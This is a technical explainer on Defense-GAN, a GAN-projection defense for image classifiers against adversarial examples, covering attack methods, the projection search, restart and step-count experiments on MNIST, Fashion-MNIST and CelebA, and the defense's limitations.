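# Defense-GAN: projecting images onto a generator's range, and how the defense was broken

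## Adversarial images, threat models and generative networks

Defense-GAN is a method for protecting image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures, from pictures altered to fool them. It replaces each incoming picture with the closest one that a separate image-generating network can produce, and the classifier labels the replacement. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), who proposed the method in *Defense-GAN*, reported that it worked consistently against several kinds of attack. The same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the accuracy of a defended digit classifier to 55%. The significance of that result depends on what the attacker may change and know, and on which pictures the generating network can produce.

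### What an attacker changes and knows

A classifier receives a greyscale image x as a list of n numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of n numbers, to get x′ = x + δ. x′ is an adversarial image if it is close to x but the classifier gives it a label other than the true label of x. A person usually sees the same thing in both images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a simple case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why small changes can have such a large effect. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's n pixels, each pixel can be moved by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. For weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n, so the effect increases with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. On an image of 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 shifts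 the sum by 78.4m, about as much as changing 78 pixels of average weight from 0 to 1. The researchers argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

Researchers commonly use two norms to measure how close the altered image is to the original. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Switching one pixel from fully off to fully on has a size of 1.0 under either norm. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has a size of only 0.3 in l-infinity but 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 in l2, since 28 is the square root of 784. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

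Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly with the defense switched on. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and distortion limit. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, a weak attack makes the defense look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to get. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

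The threat model specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defense. Defense-GAN makes random choices during classification, and whether a white-box attacker should know these is a borderline question. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know how the defense draws its random numbers but not which ones it draws. Samangouei and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which the attacker knew the random numbers too.

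A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters of the classifier or the defense, but can submit images and see the labels the classifier returns. In the Defense-GAN tests, this attacker started with 150 images, added synthetic images labelled by querying the target, and trained a substitute classifier on the combined set. Images that fool the substitute often fool the target too, a property called transfer.

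An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defense after that defense is completely specified. White-box access does not by itself make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has every weight of the defended system can still run a standard attack that the defense blocks.

### The three attacks in the original tests

Training a classifier means reducing a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the output for image x departs from the true label y. An attacker can take the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and so learn for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it makes the error worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

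δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method is quick and crude. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. Samangouei and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.3.

RAND+FGSM puts a random step first. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had studied networks trained on images from single-step attacks of this sort, a practice known as adversarial training. They found that such networks can end up with a loss surface that curves sharply right around each data point, so that the gradient there points the wrong way. Their remedy was to step off the point before measuring:

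x′ = x + α · sign(random noise), and then x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ J(x′, y))

The total change to any pixel still stays within ε. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single-step attack made one adversarially trained network misclassify 26.6% of images. Adding the random step first raised the error rate to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so for this network a random first step worked better than one along the local gradient. The Defense-GAN tests used ε = 0.3 and α = 0.05.

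The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. It minimizes

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term is the distortion. The function f measures how far the classifier still is from the error the attacker wants. In the version that Carlini and Wagner settled on, f is the gap between the best score among the other labels and the score of the desired wrong label, and it falls to zero or below once the wrong label wins. The constant c trades one term against the other. In their digit experiments the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1; with c above 1 it always succeeded, at the price of more distortion than necessary. They therefore searched for the smallest workable c, running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value they tried. Against an undefended digit classifier the resulting perturbations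 had a mean l2 length of 1.36 when the attacker took the easiest wrong label and 2.60 when the attacker had to reach the hardest. The Defense-GAN tests used the l2 version and accepted any wrong label.

All of these attacks need a usable gradient from the classifier's output back to the pixels. If a defense processes the image before classification, that gradient has to pass through the defense.

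### Generators and the images they can produce

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, takes a latent code z, a short vector of k random numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, receives both real training images and generated ones and outputs the probability that a given image is real. Training alternates between the two, with D trying to raise and G trying to lower the quantity

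E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random codes. At the ideal end point the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

*Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes two ways in which training can fail in practice. If either network gets well ahead of the other, the gradients shrink until neither improves. The generator may also suffer mode collapse, in which it produces only a few convincing kinds of image and doesn't cover the variety of the training data. Mode collapse would be a serious fault in a defense that has to reproduce any legitimate image it receives.

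Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou changed the GAN training objective in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). They argued that real and generated images each occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and that two such thin sets hardly ever overlap. Without overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of difference behind the original GAN, stops being informative. Suppose all the real data sit at the point 0 on a line and all the generated data at the point t. The divergence has the same value for every t other than 0, so it provides no gradient for moving t closer to 0. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is the mass moved times the distance it travels. In this example it equals the distance between the two points, so it shrinks steadily as they approach.

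The Wasserstein variant (WGAN) accordingly replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs a score of any size where the discriminator gave a probability. The objective becomes the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones:

E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

A Lipschitz constraint limits how steeply the critic's score may change from one image to the next, which keeps the critic from exaggerating tiny differences without bound. Samangouei and colleagues chose a WGAN because it trains more stably. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that using a WGAN does not remove mode collapse.

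The range of the generator is the set of all images G(z) that it can produce from any latent code z. Each code has k numbers, far fewer than the number of pixels in the image. In an example from *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), a 100-number code determines all 4,096 pixels of a 64 × 64 image. However much the generator bends and folds the latent space, its range has at most k dimensions, a bound that *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) takes from earlier work by Arjovsky and Bottou. Similarly, a pencil line on a sheet of paper has only one dimension, because the distance along the line is enough to fix a position on it, and the line covers no area however much it winds.

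This looked promising for defense because moving an image to the nearest point of the range would remove most of a small random perturbation. With k = 100 and images of 784 pixels, small changes to the code move an image in at most 100 independent directions, and at least 684 others lead out of the range. On average, about 87% of a random perturbation's squared length would lie in those 684 directions, and projection would remove that part. However, an attacker does not choose a perturbation at random, and the range's low dimension does not determine how a classifier behaves on the images inside it.

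### Datasets and the unit of distortion

The experiments mostly use small pictures.

- MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, as greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same format and the same number of images, but shows articles of clothing.
- CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of faces, which Samangouei and colleagues cropped to 64 × 64 pixels and classified by gender.
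- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes and is a good deal harder than MNIST.

Most of the argument about Defense-GAN relies on MNIST, which is an unusually easy dataset to defend. Nearly all of its pixels are black or white, and Tramèr and colleagues observe that forcing every pixel to one or the other yields about as much robustness as adversarial training does. A defense may therefore succeed on MNIST partly because of the dataset.

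The literature on Defense-GAN reports l2 distortion per pixel, which is an awkward unit. Athalye and colleagues divide the Euclidean length of the perturbation by the number of pixels. They found that fooling an undefended MNIST classifier took perturbations with a mean l2 length of 1.45. Dividing by the 784 pixels in an MNIST image gives 0.00185, which they print as 0.0019.

The root-mean-square distortion is about 0.052, not 0.0019, although the paper uses that phrase in describing its unit. It is the square root of the average squared change, which equals the length divided by √784 = 28, or 1.45 / 28. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, this is a change of about 13 levels, which is small but not negligible. A typical change of 0.0019 would be half a level and invisible.

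### Cleaning the input

By 2017 researchers had tried several ways of making classifiers robust. Some added adversarial images to the training data, and others changed the training procedure to shrink the gradients that attackers use. Others left the classifier unchanged and tried to remove the perturbation from the image before classification. Generative models seemed well suited to this because they learn the distribution of unaltered images and need no examples of attacks. Several defenses from 2017 and 2018 used them this way, including MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

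## How Defense-GAN projects an image before classifying it

Defense-GAN's generator only turns latent codes into images, so the defense has to search for the code whose image best matches the input. MagNet instead cleans an image in a single pass through an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

### Training the generator and searching for a code

Samangouei and colleagues first trained a WGAN on clean images from the classifier's training set, 50,000 each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, without using the labels. They followed an improved training procedure that Gulrajani and colleagues published in 2017. The generator is a small network with one fully connected layer and three convolutional layers, and its last operation keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. After training, the generator's weights stay fixed and the critic is no longer used.

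When an image x arrives, the defense looks for the code z* that minimizes the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared pixel differences:

‖G(z) − x‖₂²

No formula gives z* directly, so the defense uses gradient descent. It draws a random code z₀ and improves it in small steps:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖₂² = zₜ − 2η · J(zₜ)ᵀ (G(zₜ) − x)

Here η is the step size, and J is the table of derivatives showing how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. Each step uses J and the pixel-by-pixel differences between the generated image and the input to move the code slightly in a direction that shrinks those differences. The appendix to the Defense-GAN paper gives this update with a plus sign, which would increase the error. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, write it with the minus sign that descent requires.

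The search stops after L steps, even if it has not converged. The defense repeats it from R independent random codes and keeps the result with the smallest error. These repeats are called random restarts. The standard setting for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was L = 200 and R = 10, or 2,000 gradient steps for each image. On CelebA the researchers used only two restarts. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, who later attacked the defense, list a step size of 10 and a momentum of 0.7 for the original setting in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). With this momentum, each update also carries over 70% of the previous one.

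Leaving out the momentum, the whole procedure is:

```
Once, before use:
    train a WGAN on clean images and keep the generator G
    train a classifier C

For each input image x:
    best_error = infinity
    repeat R times:
        z = random code from a standard Gaussian
        repeat L times:
            z = z - eta * gradient of ||G(z) - x||^2 with respect to z
        error = ||G(z) - x||^2
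        if error < best_error:
            best_error = error
            z_star = z
    return C(G(z_star))
```

The search minimizes only pixel distance and does not use the classifier. The defense has access only to the image it receives, so if an attacker has added a perturbation δ to a clean image x, gradient descent tries to match x + δ.

The search for a latent code came from compressed sensing, the problem of rebuilding a signal x from a small number of noisy measurements y = Ax + ζ, where A is a known matrix and ζ is noise. In 2017 Bora and colleagues proposed searching a generator's latent space for a code whose image would produce the observed measurements. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa, who also developed Defense-GAN, extended that method in a companion paper, *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Defense-GAN solves the case where A leaves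 the image unchanged and ζ is the attacker's perturbation.

The only difference between the two versions is that Kabkab and colleagues, in their compressed-sensing work, added a penalty λ‖z‖₂², which favours codes that a Gaussian draw would plausibly produce. Without this penalty, Defense-GAN's search may end at a code that the generator rarely received in training. Only the random start and the limited number of steps discourage this.

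### Why the search needs several starts

If the generator were linear, the reconstruction error would be convex, shaped like a single bowl, and gradient descent with suitable steps would reach the bottom from any starting point. A neural network's range is curved, so the error can have several separate low points, and gradient descent goes to the bottom of whichever basin it starts in.

A generator with a one-number code and a two-pixel image is enough to see this. Let

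G(z) = (z, z²) and x = (0.2, 1)

The range is a parabola, and the input lies above it, inside the curve. (The second pixel may exceed 1 here, which doesn't matter for the example.) The reconstruction error and its slope are

E(z) = (z − 0.2)² + (z² − 1)²

E′(z) = 4z³ − 2z − 0.4

The slope is zero at three codes:

| Code z | Image G(z) | Error E(z) | What lies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.791 | (0.791, 0.626) | 0.489 | the lowest point |
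| −0.222 | (−0.222, 0.049) | 1.082 | the hump between the basins |
| −0.570 | (−0.570, 0.324) | 1.049 | a worse local minimum |

Suppose the step size is 0.05 and the search starts at z = 1. The slope there is 4 − 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so one step gives 1 − 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.92, and the error falls from 0.64 to about 0.54. From z = −1, the slope is −2.4 and one step gives −0.88. The error again falls, from 1.44 to about 1.22, but this run is heading toward the worse minimum. It will stop near −0.570 because moving further right would first increase the error.

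With small steps, every start below −0.222 ends in the worse basin. A standard normal draw falls there about 41% of the time. The chance that ten independent draws all do so is 0.412¹⁰, or about 0.014%. Otherwise, at least one run reaches the better minimum, and the defense keeps it because its error is lower.

More generally, if one start reaches the best basin with probability p, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − p)^R. In the toy example, p is 0.59. If p were 0.05, ten starts would still miss about 60% of the time, and reducing the failure rate to 1% would take 90 starts. For a real generator, p is unknown and can vary between images. A miss can change the classification, since the best image in a worse basin may show a different digit. In the MNIST tests, accuracy rose steeply with the number of restarts.

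Theory is of limited help in choosing L and R. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) proves that a gradient method finds the global minimum when the measurements are free of noise, but only for generators with random weights. It leaves open how to model the weights of a trained generator. *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) reports that, in practice, finding a good code typically takes hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts. The standard setting of 200 steps is near the low end of that range.

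Defense-GAN only approximates the projection, because it returns the best image that gradient descent found, which may not be the image in the generator's range closest to the input. Jalal and colleagues draw the same distinction between exact and approximate projection for Invert-and-Classify (INC), their name for the generic scheme of projecting an image onto a generator's range and classifying the result. Their version also rejects an input if its reconstruction error is too large. The basic Defense-GAN classifies every input, although Samangouei and colleagues suggest using the error as a separate test for attacks.

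Even an exact projection can be unstable. In the toy example, the point of the parabola closest to (0.01, 1) has a code of about 0.71, and the point closest to (−0.01, 1) has a code of about −0.71. Changing one pixel of the input by 0.02 therefore moves the projected point to the other side of the curve, a distance of about 1.4. This happens because both inputs lie far from the range and almost halfway between two parts of it.

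### Running time

The search makes classification much slower than a single pass through a network. On one NVIDIA GTX TITAN X GPU, Samangouei and colleagues measured an average of 0.17 seconds to reconstruct an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image with L = 50 and R = 10. The time doubled whenever L doubled, reaching about 0.68 seconds at L = 200. At that rate, 10,000 test images take just under two hours.

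Adding restarts increases the running time much less than adding steps does, because the restarts are independent and a GPU can run them in parallel. With L = 200, going from one restart to twenty raised the time from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds. The steps within a run can't be parallelized, since each one starts from the previous one's result. The researchers considered these times acceptable for most applications, which may be fair for sorting photographs but not for a system that has to react to video.

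### Training the classifier on originals or reconstructions

Defense-GAN gives generated images to a classifier that normally learns from real ones. Samangouei and colleagues tested two ways of training the classifier. In Defense-GAN-Orig, the classifier trains on the original images, and images are projected only at test time. In Defense-GAN-Rec, the training images are projected too, and the classifier trains on these reconstructions with the original labels.

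Orig is the simpler variant, because an operator can put the projection in front of an existing classifier without changing it. However, that classifier hasn't been trained on images with the generator's artifacts, such as strokes that are a little too smooth. Rec removes that mismatch, but reconstructing 50,000 training images at 0.68 seconds each takes more than nine hours. Samangouei and colleagues warn in the notes to their released code that computing reconstructions during training is slow when L is large. Retraining also can't recover information lost in the projection. If the search turns a 4 into a convincing 9, the classifier receives a picture of a 9 with the label 4.

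If the generator could reproduce every clean image almost perfectly, the two training sets would be nearly identical and the variants should perform equally well. A performance gap between the variants on clean images is therefore a sign that reconstructions differ from originals in ways that affect the classifier.

Samangouei and colleagues present Defense-GAN as an addition that does not change how the classifier is trained, which describes Orig better than Rec. They report black-box results for both variants, but the white-box accuracies in their main table are for Rec.

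### The case for the defense

The argument for Defense-GAN rests on four premises:

1. Clean images lie near the generator's range, and the search recovers them well enough for the classifier to keep its accuracy.
2. Adversarial perturbations point mostly out of the range, so projection removes most of them.
3. An attacker cannot usefully differentiate through the search, and so cannot aim a gradient-based attack at the whole system.
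4. The range itself holds no images that are close to real ones and that the classifier gets wrong.

Samangouei and colleagues state the first three in some form and leave the last one unstated.

For the claim that clean images survive, they cite a theorem from the compressed-sensing paper by Kabkab and colleagues. Let Gₜ be the generator after t steps of training. Under the theorem's conditions,

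E_x [ min_z ‖Gₜ(z) − x‖₂ ] → 0 as t → ∞

where the average runs over clean images. In words, the expected distance from a clean image to its closest match in the range shrinks to zero. The proof starts from an earlier result by Goodfellow and colleagues that, in an idealized form of GAN training, the distribution of generated images converges to that of the real ones. Wherever the generator has positive probability density it can reproduce the image exactly, and the error is zero. The remaining images eventually account for a vanishing share of the data. Since pixel values are bounded, the error on them is bounded too, and their contribution to the average disappears.

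The conditions require both networks to have enough capacity to represent the data, the discriminator to reach its optimum at every update, and each generator update to improve the training objective. The images must also come from a continuous distribution with bounded values. Kabkab and colleagues concede that the conditions "may be too strict in practice", because bringing the discriminator to its optimum at every step might be numerically infeasible.

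The proof also assumes that the generated images have a probability density over the whole space of pixel values. A generator whose code is shorter than the image has no such density, because its range fills no volume in that space. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the generators that Defense-GAN uses. Its conclusion may still be roughly right, since such a range can pass close to most real images, but whether it does has to be measured.

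The theorem also concerns the original GAN objective, while the defense uses a WGAN. To extend the result to WGANs, Samangouei and colleagues assume that training makes the generated distribution converge to the real one. They add a lemma that the WGAN objective reaches its optimum only when the two distributions agree, except possibly on a set of zero volume. The lemma doesn't show that training reaches this optimum. Even if training did, the theorem is about the closest image in the generator's range, which 200 steps of gradient descent may not find. It is also about an average, so unusual images may still be reconstructed poorly.

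No theorem shows that projection removes perturbations, and Samangouei and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They expect adversarial noise to follow a different distribution from the training images. Chen and colleagues use the name "on-manifold conjecture" for the idea behind this family of defenses, the conjecture that normal images lie on a low-dimensional surface and adversarial images lie off it.

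A short calculation shows how little geometry alone guarantees. Let m be the distance from a clean image x to the range. The attacker's image x + δ is then at most m + ‖δ‖ from the range, so the exact projection moves it by no more than that. The projected image can differ from x by this distance plus the original perturbation:

‖G(z*) − x‖₂ ≤ m + 2‖δ‖₂

If gradient descent ends at a distance s above the minimum, the bound grows by s. Projection onto a flat surface never lengthens a perturbation of a point on that surface. On a curved range, the projected image can be up to twice as far from the clean image as the attacker's version was, even when the clean image lies in the range and the search finds the closest point. Whether projection removes a perturbation therefore depends on the shape of the range near x and on which perturbation the attacker picks.

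The premise about differentiation concerns the attacker's method rather than the images. Samangouei and colleagues argue that backpropagating through L steps of gradient descent takes a prohibitive amount of computation as L grows. If they are right, adversarial images may still exist but be hard to find with that gradient. An attacker using another search method would not need it.

The defense therefore depends mostly on the unstated premise. Suppose that an image G(z′) in the range lies close to a real digit and the classifier mislabels it. An exact projection returns this image unchanged, with a reconstruction error of zero, so the classifier still mislabels it and a better search would not help. Conversely, if the classifier correctly labels every image in the range within m + 2‖δ‖ of x, the inequality above guarantees that exact projection is safe against every perturbation of length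 ‖δ‖ or less, whatever its direction and whatever gradients the attacker can compute.

A useful generator has to cover the ways people really write digits and leave out the nearby images that the classifier misreads. Making the generator more or less expressive isn't enough to achieve both. A generator that could produce every possible image would reconstruct adversarial images as perfectly as clean ones. If a generator could produce only ten images, one standard picture of each digit, a competent classifier would label them all correctly, but an unusual 7 would be replaced with whichever picture had the closest pixels, which could easily be the 1. WGAN training pushes the generator to cover real handwriting, but its objective doesn't include the classifier.

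## How search settings and the generator limited clean accuracy

Defense-GAN assumes that projection changes clean images little enough for the classifier to keep its accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues measured this in an appendix by varying the number of gradient steps L and the number of restarts R. They used one classifier, Model F, a small convolutional network without dropout (switching off random units during training). At each setting they also ran a black-box FGSM attack with ε = 0.3.

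### Steps and restarts on MNIST

The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that Model F labelled correctly. The Rec version was trained on projected images and the Orig version on the original ones. The first seven rows vary L, and the last five vary R.

| L | R | Clean, Rec | Clean, Orig | Attacked, Rec | Attacked, Orig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7 | 91.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
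| 50 | 10 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 800 | 10 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| 1600 | 10 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 53.3 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
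| 100 | 20 | 99.7 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

Clean accuracy rises with both the number of steps (L) and the number of restarts (R), and more steeply with restarts. Rec mislabels about 30% of the digits with a single run of 100 steps, but only 0.3% with twenty such runs. The combination L = 100 and R = 10 appears in both series, and its two clean Rec results differ by 0.8 points. One of them has a reported spread of ±1.6 points, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

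At the standard setting of L = 200 and R = 10, an independent test gave almost the same result as the Orig column. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), a paper about attacking defenses that hide their gradients, reports a classifier that scored 99.26% on MNIST test images and 97.13% on the generator's output. The projection lowered accuracy by about two points, which almost quadrupled the error rate, from 0.74% to 2.87%.

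Most of this loss seems to come from the search rather than the generator. Samangouei and colleagues don't give Model F's accuracy without the defense, but the best of their other MNIST classifiers scores 99.7% on clean images. Model F reaches the same level with the defense when the search is long enough, so the generator must be able to produce nearly all of the test digits.

The search fails much more often on some digits than on others. If each run had a 70% chance of success on every digit, two runs would fail on about 9% of digits and five runs on only 0.2%. The actual Rec error rates are 13.8% for two runs and 4.8% for five, though this comparison treats a correct label as a successful search, which is only roughly right. A minority of digits must have a much lower chance of success per run, and these digits need ten or twenty restarts.

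More restarts are also a better use of computation than more steps. Twenty runs of 100 steps and the standard ten runs of 200 steps both take 2,000 gradient steps. The twenty shorter runs give Rec an accuracy of 99.7% on clean images and 94.6% under attack, compared with 98.6% and 92.1% for the standard setting. They also take less GPU time, 0.41 seconds per image instead of 0.68.

### Why a longer search brings back the noise

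Under attack, Rec accuracy peaks at 93.3% with L = 400 steps and falls to 90.8% with L = 1600, although clean accuracy keeps rising. The drop of 2.5 points is well outside the reported spreads of 0.3 and 0.6. Samangouei and colleagues explain that after too many steps the reconstruction retains some of the adversarial noise. Once the search has found the right digit, it can reduce the error further only by copying finer features of x + δ, some of which come from δ.

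A linear approximation makes the process clearer. Near a solution, small changes to the code move the image along a set of perpendicular directions. Let σ be how far the image moves along one of them for a unit change in the code. After t steps of plain gradient descent with step size η, the search has reproduced this fraction of whatever the input contains in that direction:

1 − (1 − 2ησ²)ᵗ

If a direction has a large effect on the image, as the slant of the digit might, and 2ησ² = 0.05, the search reproduces 72% of it within 25 steps and practically all of it within 200. For a weak direction, which might be a small kink in a stroke, with 2ησ² = 0.001, the search reproduces about 2% after 25 steps, 18% after 200 and 80% after 1,600.

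The formula applies equally to real detail and to noise. In a clean image, the weak directions contain only real detail, so a longer search can only bring the reconstruction closer to the truth. In an attacked image, they also contain noise, and past some point the harm from extra noise exceeds the benefit of extra detail. Stopping early blurs the digit a little but leaves out noise that an exact projection would keep, so it may clean the image better.

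More restarts did not lower attacked accuracy in the range tested. It was still rising at R = 20, probably because each run stopped after 100 steps, before it had fitted much in the weak directions. The extra runs mainly helped the search find a better basin. With many more restarts, the noise might start to lower attacked accuracy here too.

The defender has to choose L before knowing whether an image is clean. In the MNIST tests, accuracy on clean images was highest with the longest search, while accuracy on images attacked at ε = 0.3 was highest with 400 to 800 steps. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

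### Fashion-MNIST and the gap between Rec and Orig

The same tests on clothing went less well.

| L | R | Clean, Rec | Clean, Orig | Attacked, Rec | Attacked, Orig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 80.4 | 76.0 | 40.4 | 39.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 86.8 | 79.0 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 91.0 | 81.9 | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 91.5 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 45.9 |
| 400 | 10 | 94.9 | 85.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| 800 | 10 | 95.9 | 88.3 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
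| 1600 | 10 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 53.4 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 89.9 | 77.9 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 92.6 | 67.3 | 45.2 | 40.2 |

Attacked accuracy again rises with L, but it doesn't clearly decline in the longest searches. Rec drops from 55.2% at 800 steps to 53.4% at 1,600, but the second figure has a spread of ±2.3 points, and Orig is highest at 1,600. The evidence that long searches restore adversarial noise therefore comes mainly from MNIST.

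Samangouei and colleagues expected classifiers trained on the generator's reconstructions (Rec) and on the original images (Orig) to perform similarly, but with a single restart Rec scores 84.3% on clean Fashion-MNIST images and Orig scores 56.0%. The gap is still five points at L = 1600 gradient descent steps, whereas on MNIST it disappears by L = 800. The projected clothing images evidently differ from the originals in ways that affect classification.

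Rec can compensate for some of these differences because the search produces similar errors in training and in use. If many shirts come out as the same blurred, coat-like shape, Rec can learn that this shape usually means a shirt. Orig was trained only on real images, so it will probably classify the shape as a coat. High Rec accuracy therefore does not prove that the reconstructions are faithful.

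In the Orig column, accuracy falls from 77.9% with two restarts to 67.3% with five, then rises to 81.9% with ten. The dip is hard to explain because adding restarts to a search can't worsen the best pixel match, and the reported spreads are all under half a point. It may come from differences between separately trained networks, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

The Rec result of 96.4% at L = 1600 is also suspicious. The undefended classifiers in the paper's main text score between 74.7% and 93.5% on clean Fashion-MNIST, and Rec exceeds all of them from L = 400 onward. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, trained four classifiers with the same designs and reached at most 90.9%. Samangouei and colleagues do not explain the result or report Model F's accuracy without the defense.

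Model F may be a better classifier than the others, but that would not explain the gap between its two variants. As the search improves, projected images should approach the originals, and both variants should approach Model F's ordinary accuracy. At L = 1600 they are still five points apart. The generator could be helping the classifier by smoothing away irrelevant variation, but an error in the evaluation could produce the same numbers. Until someone reproduces the Rec figures, the Orig column is the safer guide to how much accuracy is lost through projection. At the standard setting, accuracy in that column is 83.7%, about ten points below the best undefended classifier in the paper.

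Training on reconstructions did not reliably help against black-box attacks either. Samangouei and colleagues also tested four other classifiers, each with two substitute networks, at L = 200 and R = 10. On MNIST, the two variants differ by less than a point in all eight combinations, which fits the paper's description of them as very close. On Fashion-MNIST, however, Orig is ahead in five of the eight, once by 7.9 points.

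Accuracy in these tests ranged from 88% to 94% on MNIST but only from 37% to 61% on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers blame the size of the perturbation, since ε = 0.3 makes the clothes hard even for a person to recognize. Their tests of weaker attacks partly support this. With L = 400, Model F's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST falls from 88.4% at ε = 0.1 to 51.3% at ε = 0.3, while its accuracy on MNIST falls only from 98.6% to 93.1%.

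However, the noise seems to leave enough information in most attacked images to identify the item of clothing. Li and Ji's Defense-VAE, an autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones, averaged 76.8% in the same kind of black-box test at ε = 0.3. The published Rec results for Defense-GAN average 49.1%, though the comparison favours Defense-VAE, which had trained on FGSM images of similar strength and faced attacks that Li and Ji generated themselves. In their examples, Defense-GAN often returned a garment of the wrong class.

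### What the generator cannot draw

No search can find an image that is missing from the generator's range. If a dataset has ten equally common classes and mode collapse has left the generator unable to draw one of them, the projection replaces every image of that class with a picture of something else. Orig can then score at most about 90%, whatever L and R are. Accuracy also falls, though by less, if the generator smooths away a detail that separates two classes, such as the buttons on a shirt. Rec can recover some of the loss only if the replacements still look different from genuine members of the other class.

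Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly trained GAN will reduce accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and that training GANs well was still an open research problem.

The largest images in the Defense-GAN paper were CelebA faces, with 12,288 numbers each. For these, the paper used L = 200 and R = 2 and reported the defense's accuracy only on attacked images. Under white-box FGSM, that accuracy was 91.4% to 92.6%, compared with 94.6% to 96.5% for undefended classifiers on clean images. If the attack made no image easier to classify, projection alone lowered accuracy by at most two to four percentage points, depending on the classifier.

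That is a small loss for two restarts, given that two restarts of 100 steps gave Rec only 86.2% accuracy on MNIST. The loss was probably small because the classifier only had to decide between male and female, and a reconstruction can show a different person without changing that label. The CelebA result is evidence that the search can handle larger images, but it is weak evidence about whether the generator preserves fine detail.

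CIFAR-10 would be a harder test because its animals and vehicles appear in many poses and against many backgrounds. Samangouei and colleagues made no claim about CIFAR-10, and their released code offers downloads only for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST.

Li and Ji ran the released Defense-GAN code on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Their three undefended classifiers scored 86.5%, 87.6% and 61.8% on clean images. With Defense-GAN, accuracy was between 20% and 52% under white-box attacks. Under black-box FGSM, the defense raised accuracy from 14.1% to 20.2% for one classifier and from 10.4% to 11.7% for another.

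These very low figures are weak evidence about the generator. Li and Ji were promoting a competing method, and they do not state L and R for this test. They also used ε = 0.3, about ten times the limit of 0.031 that Athalye and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. When the classifier was not retrained, Defense-VAE averaged 44.3% under the white-box attacks, only slightly better than Defense-GAN's 41.0%, so the size of the perturbation may account for much of the low accuracy.

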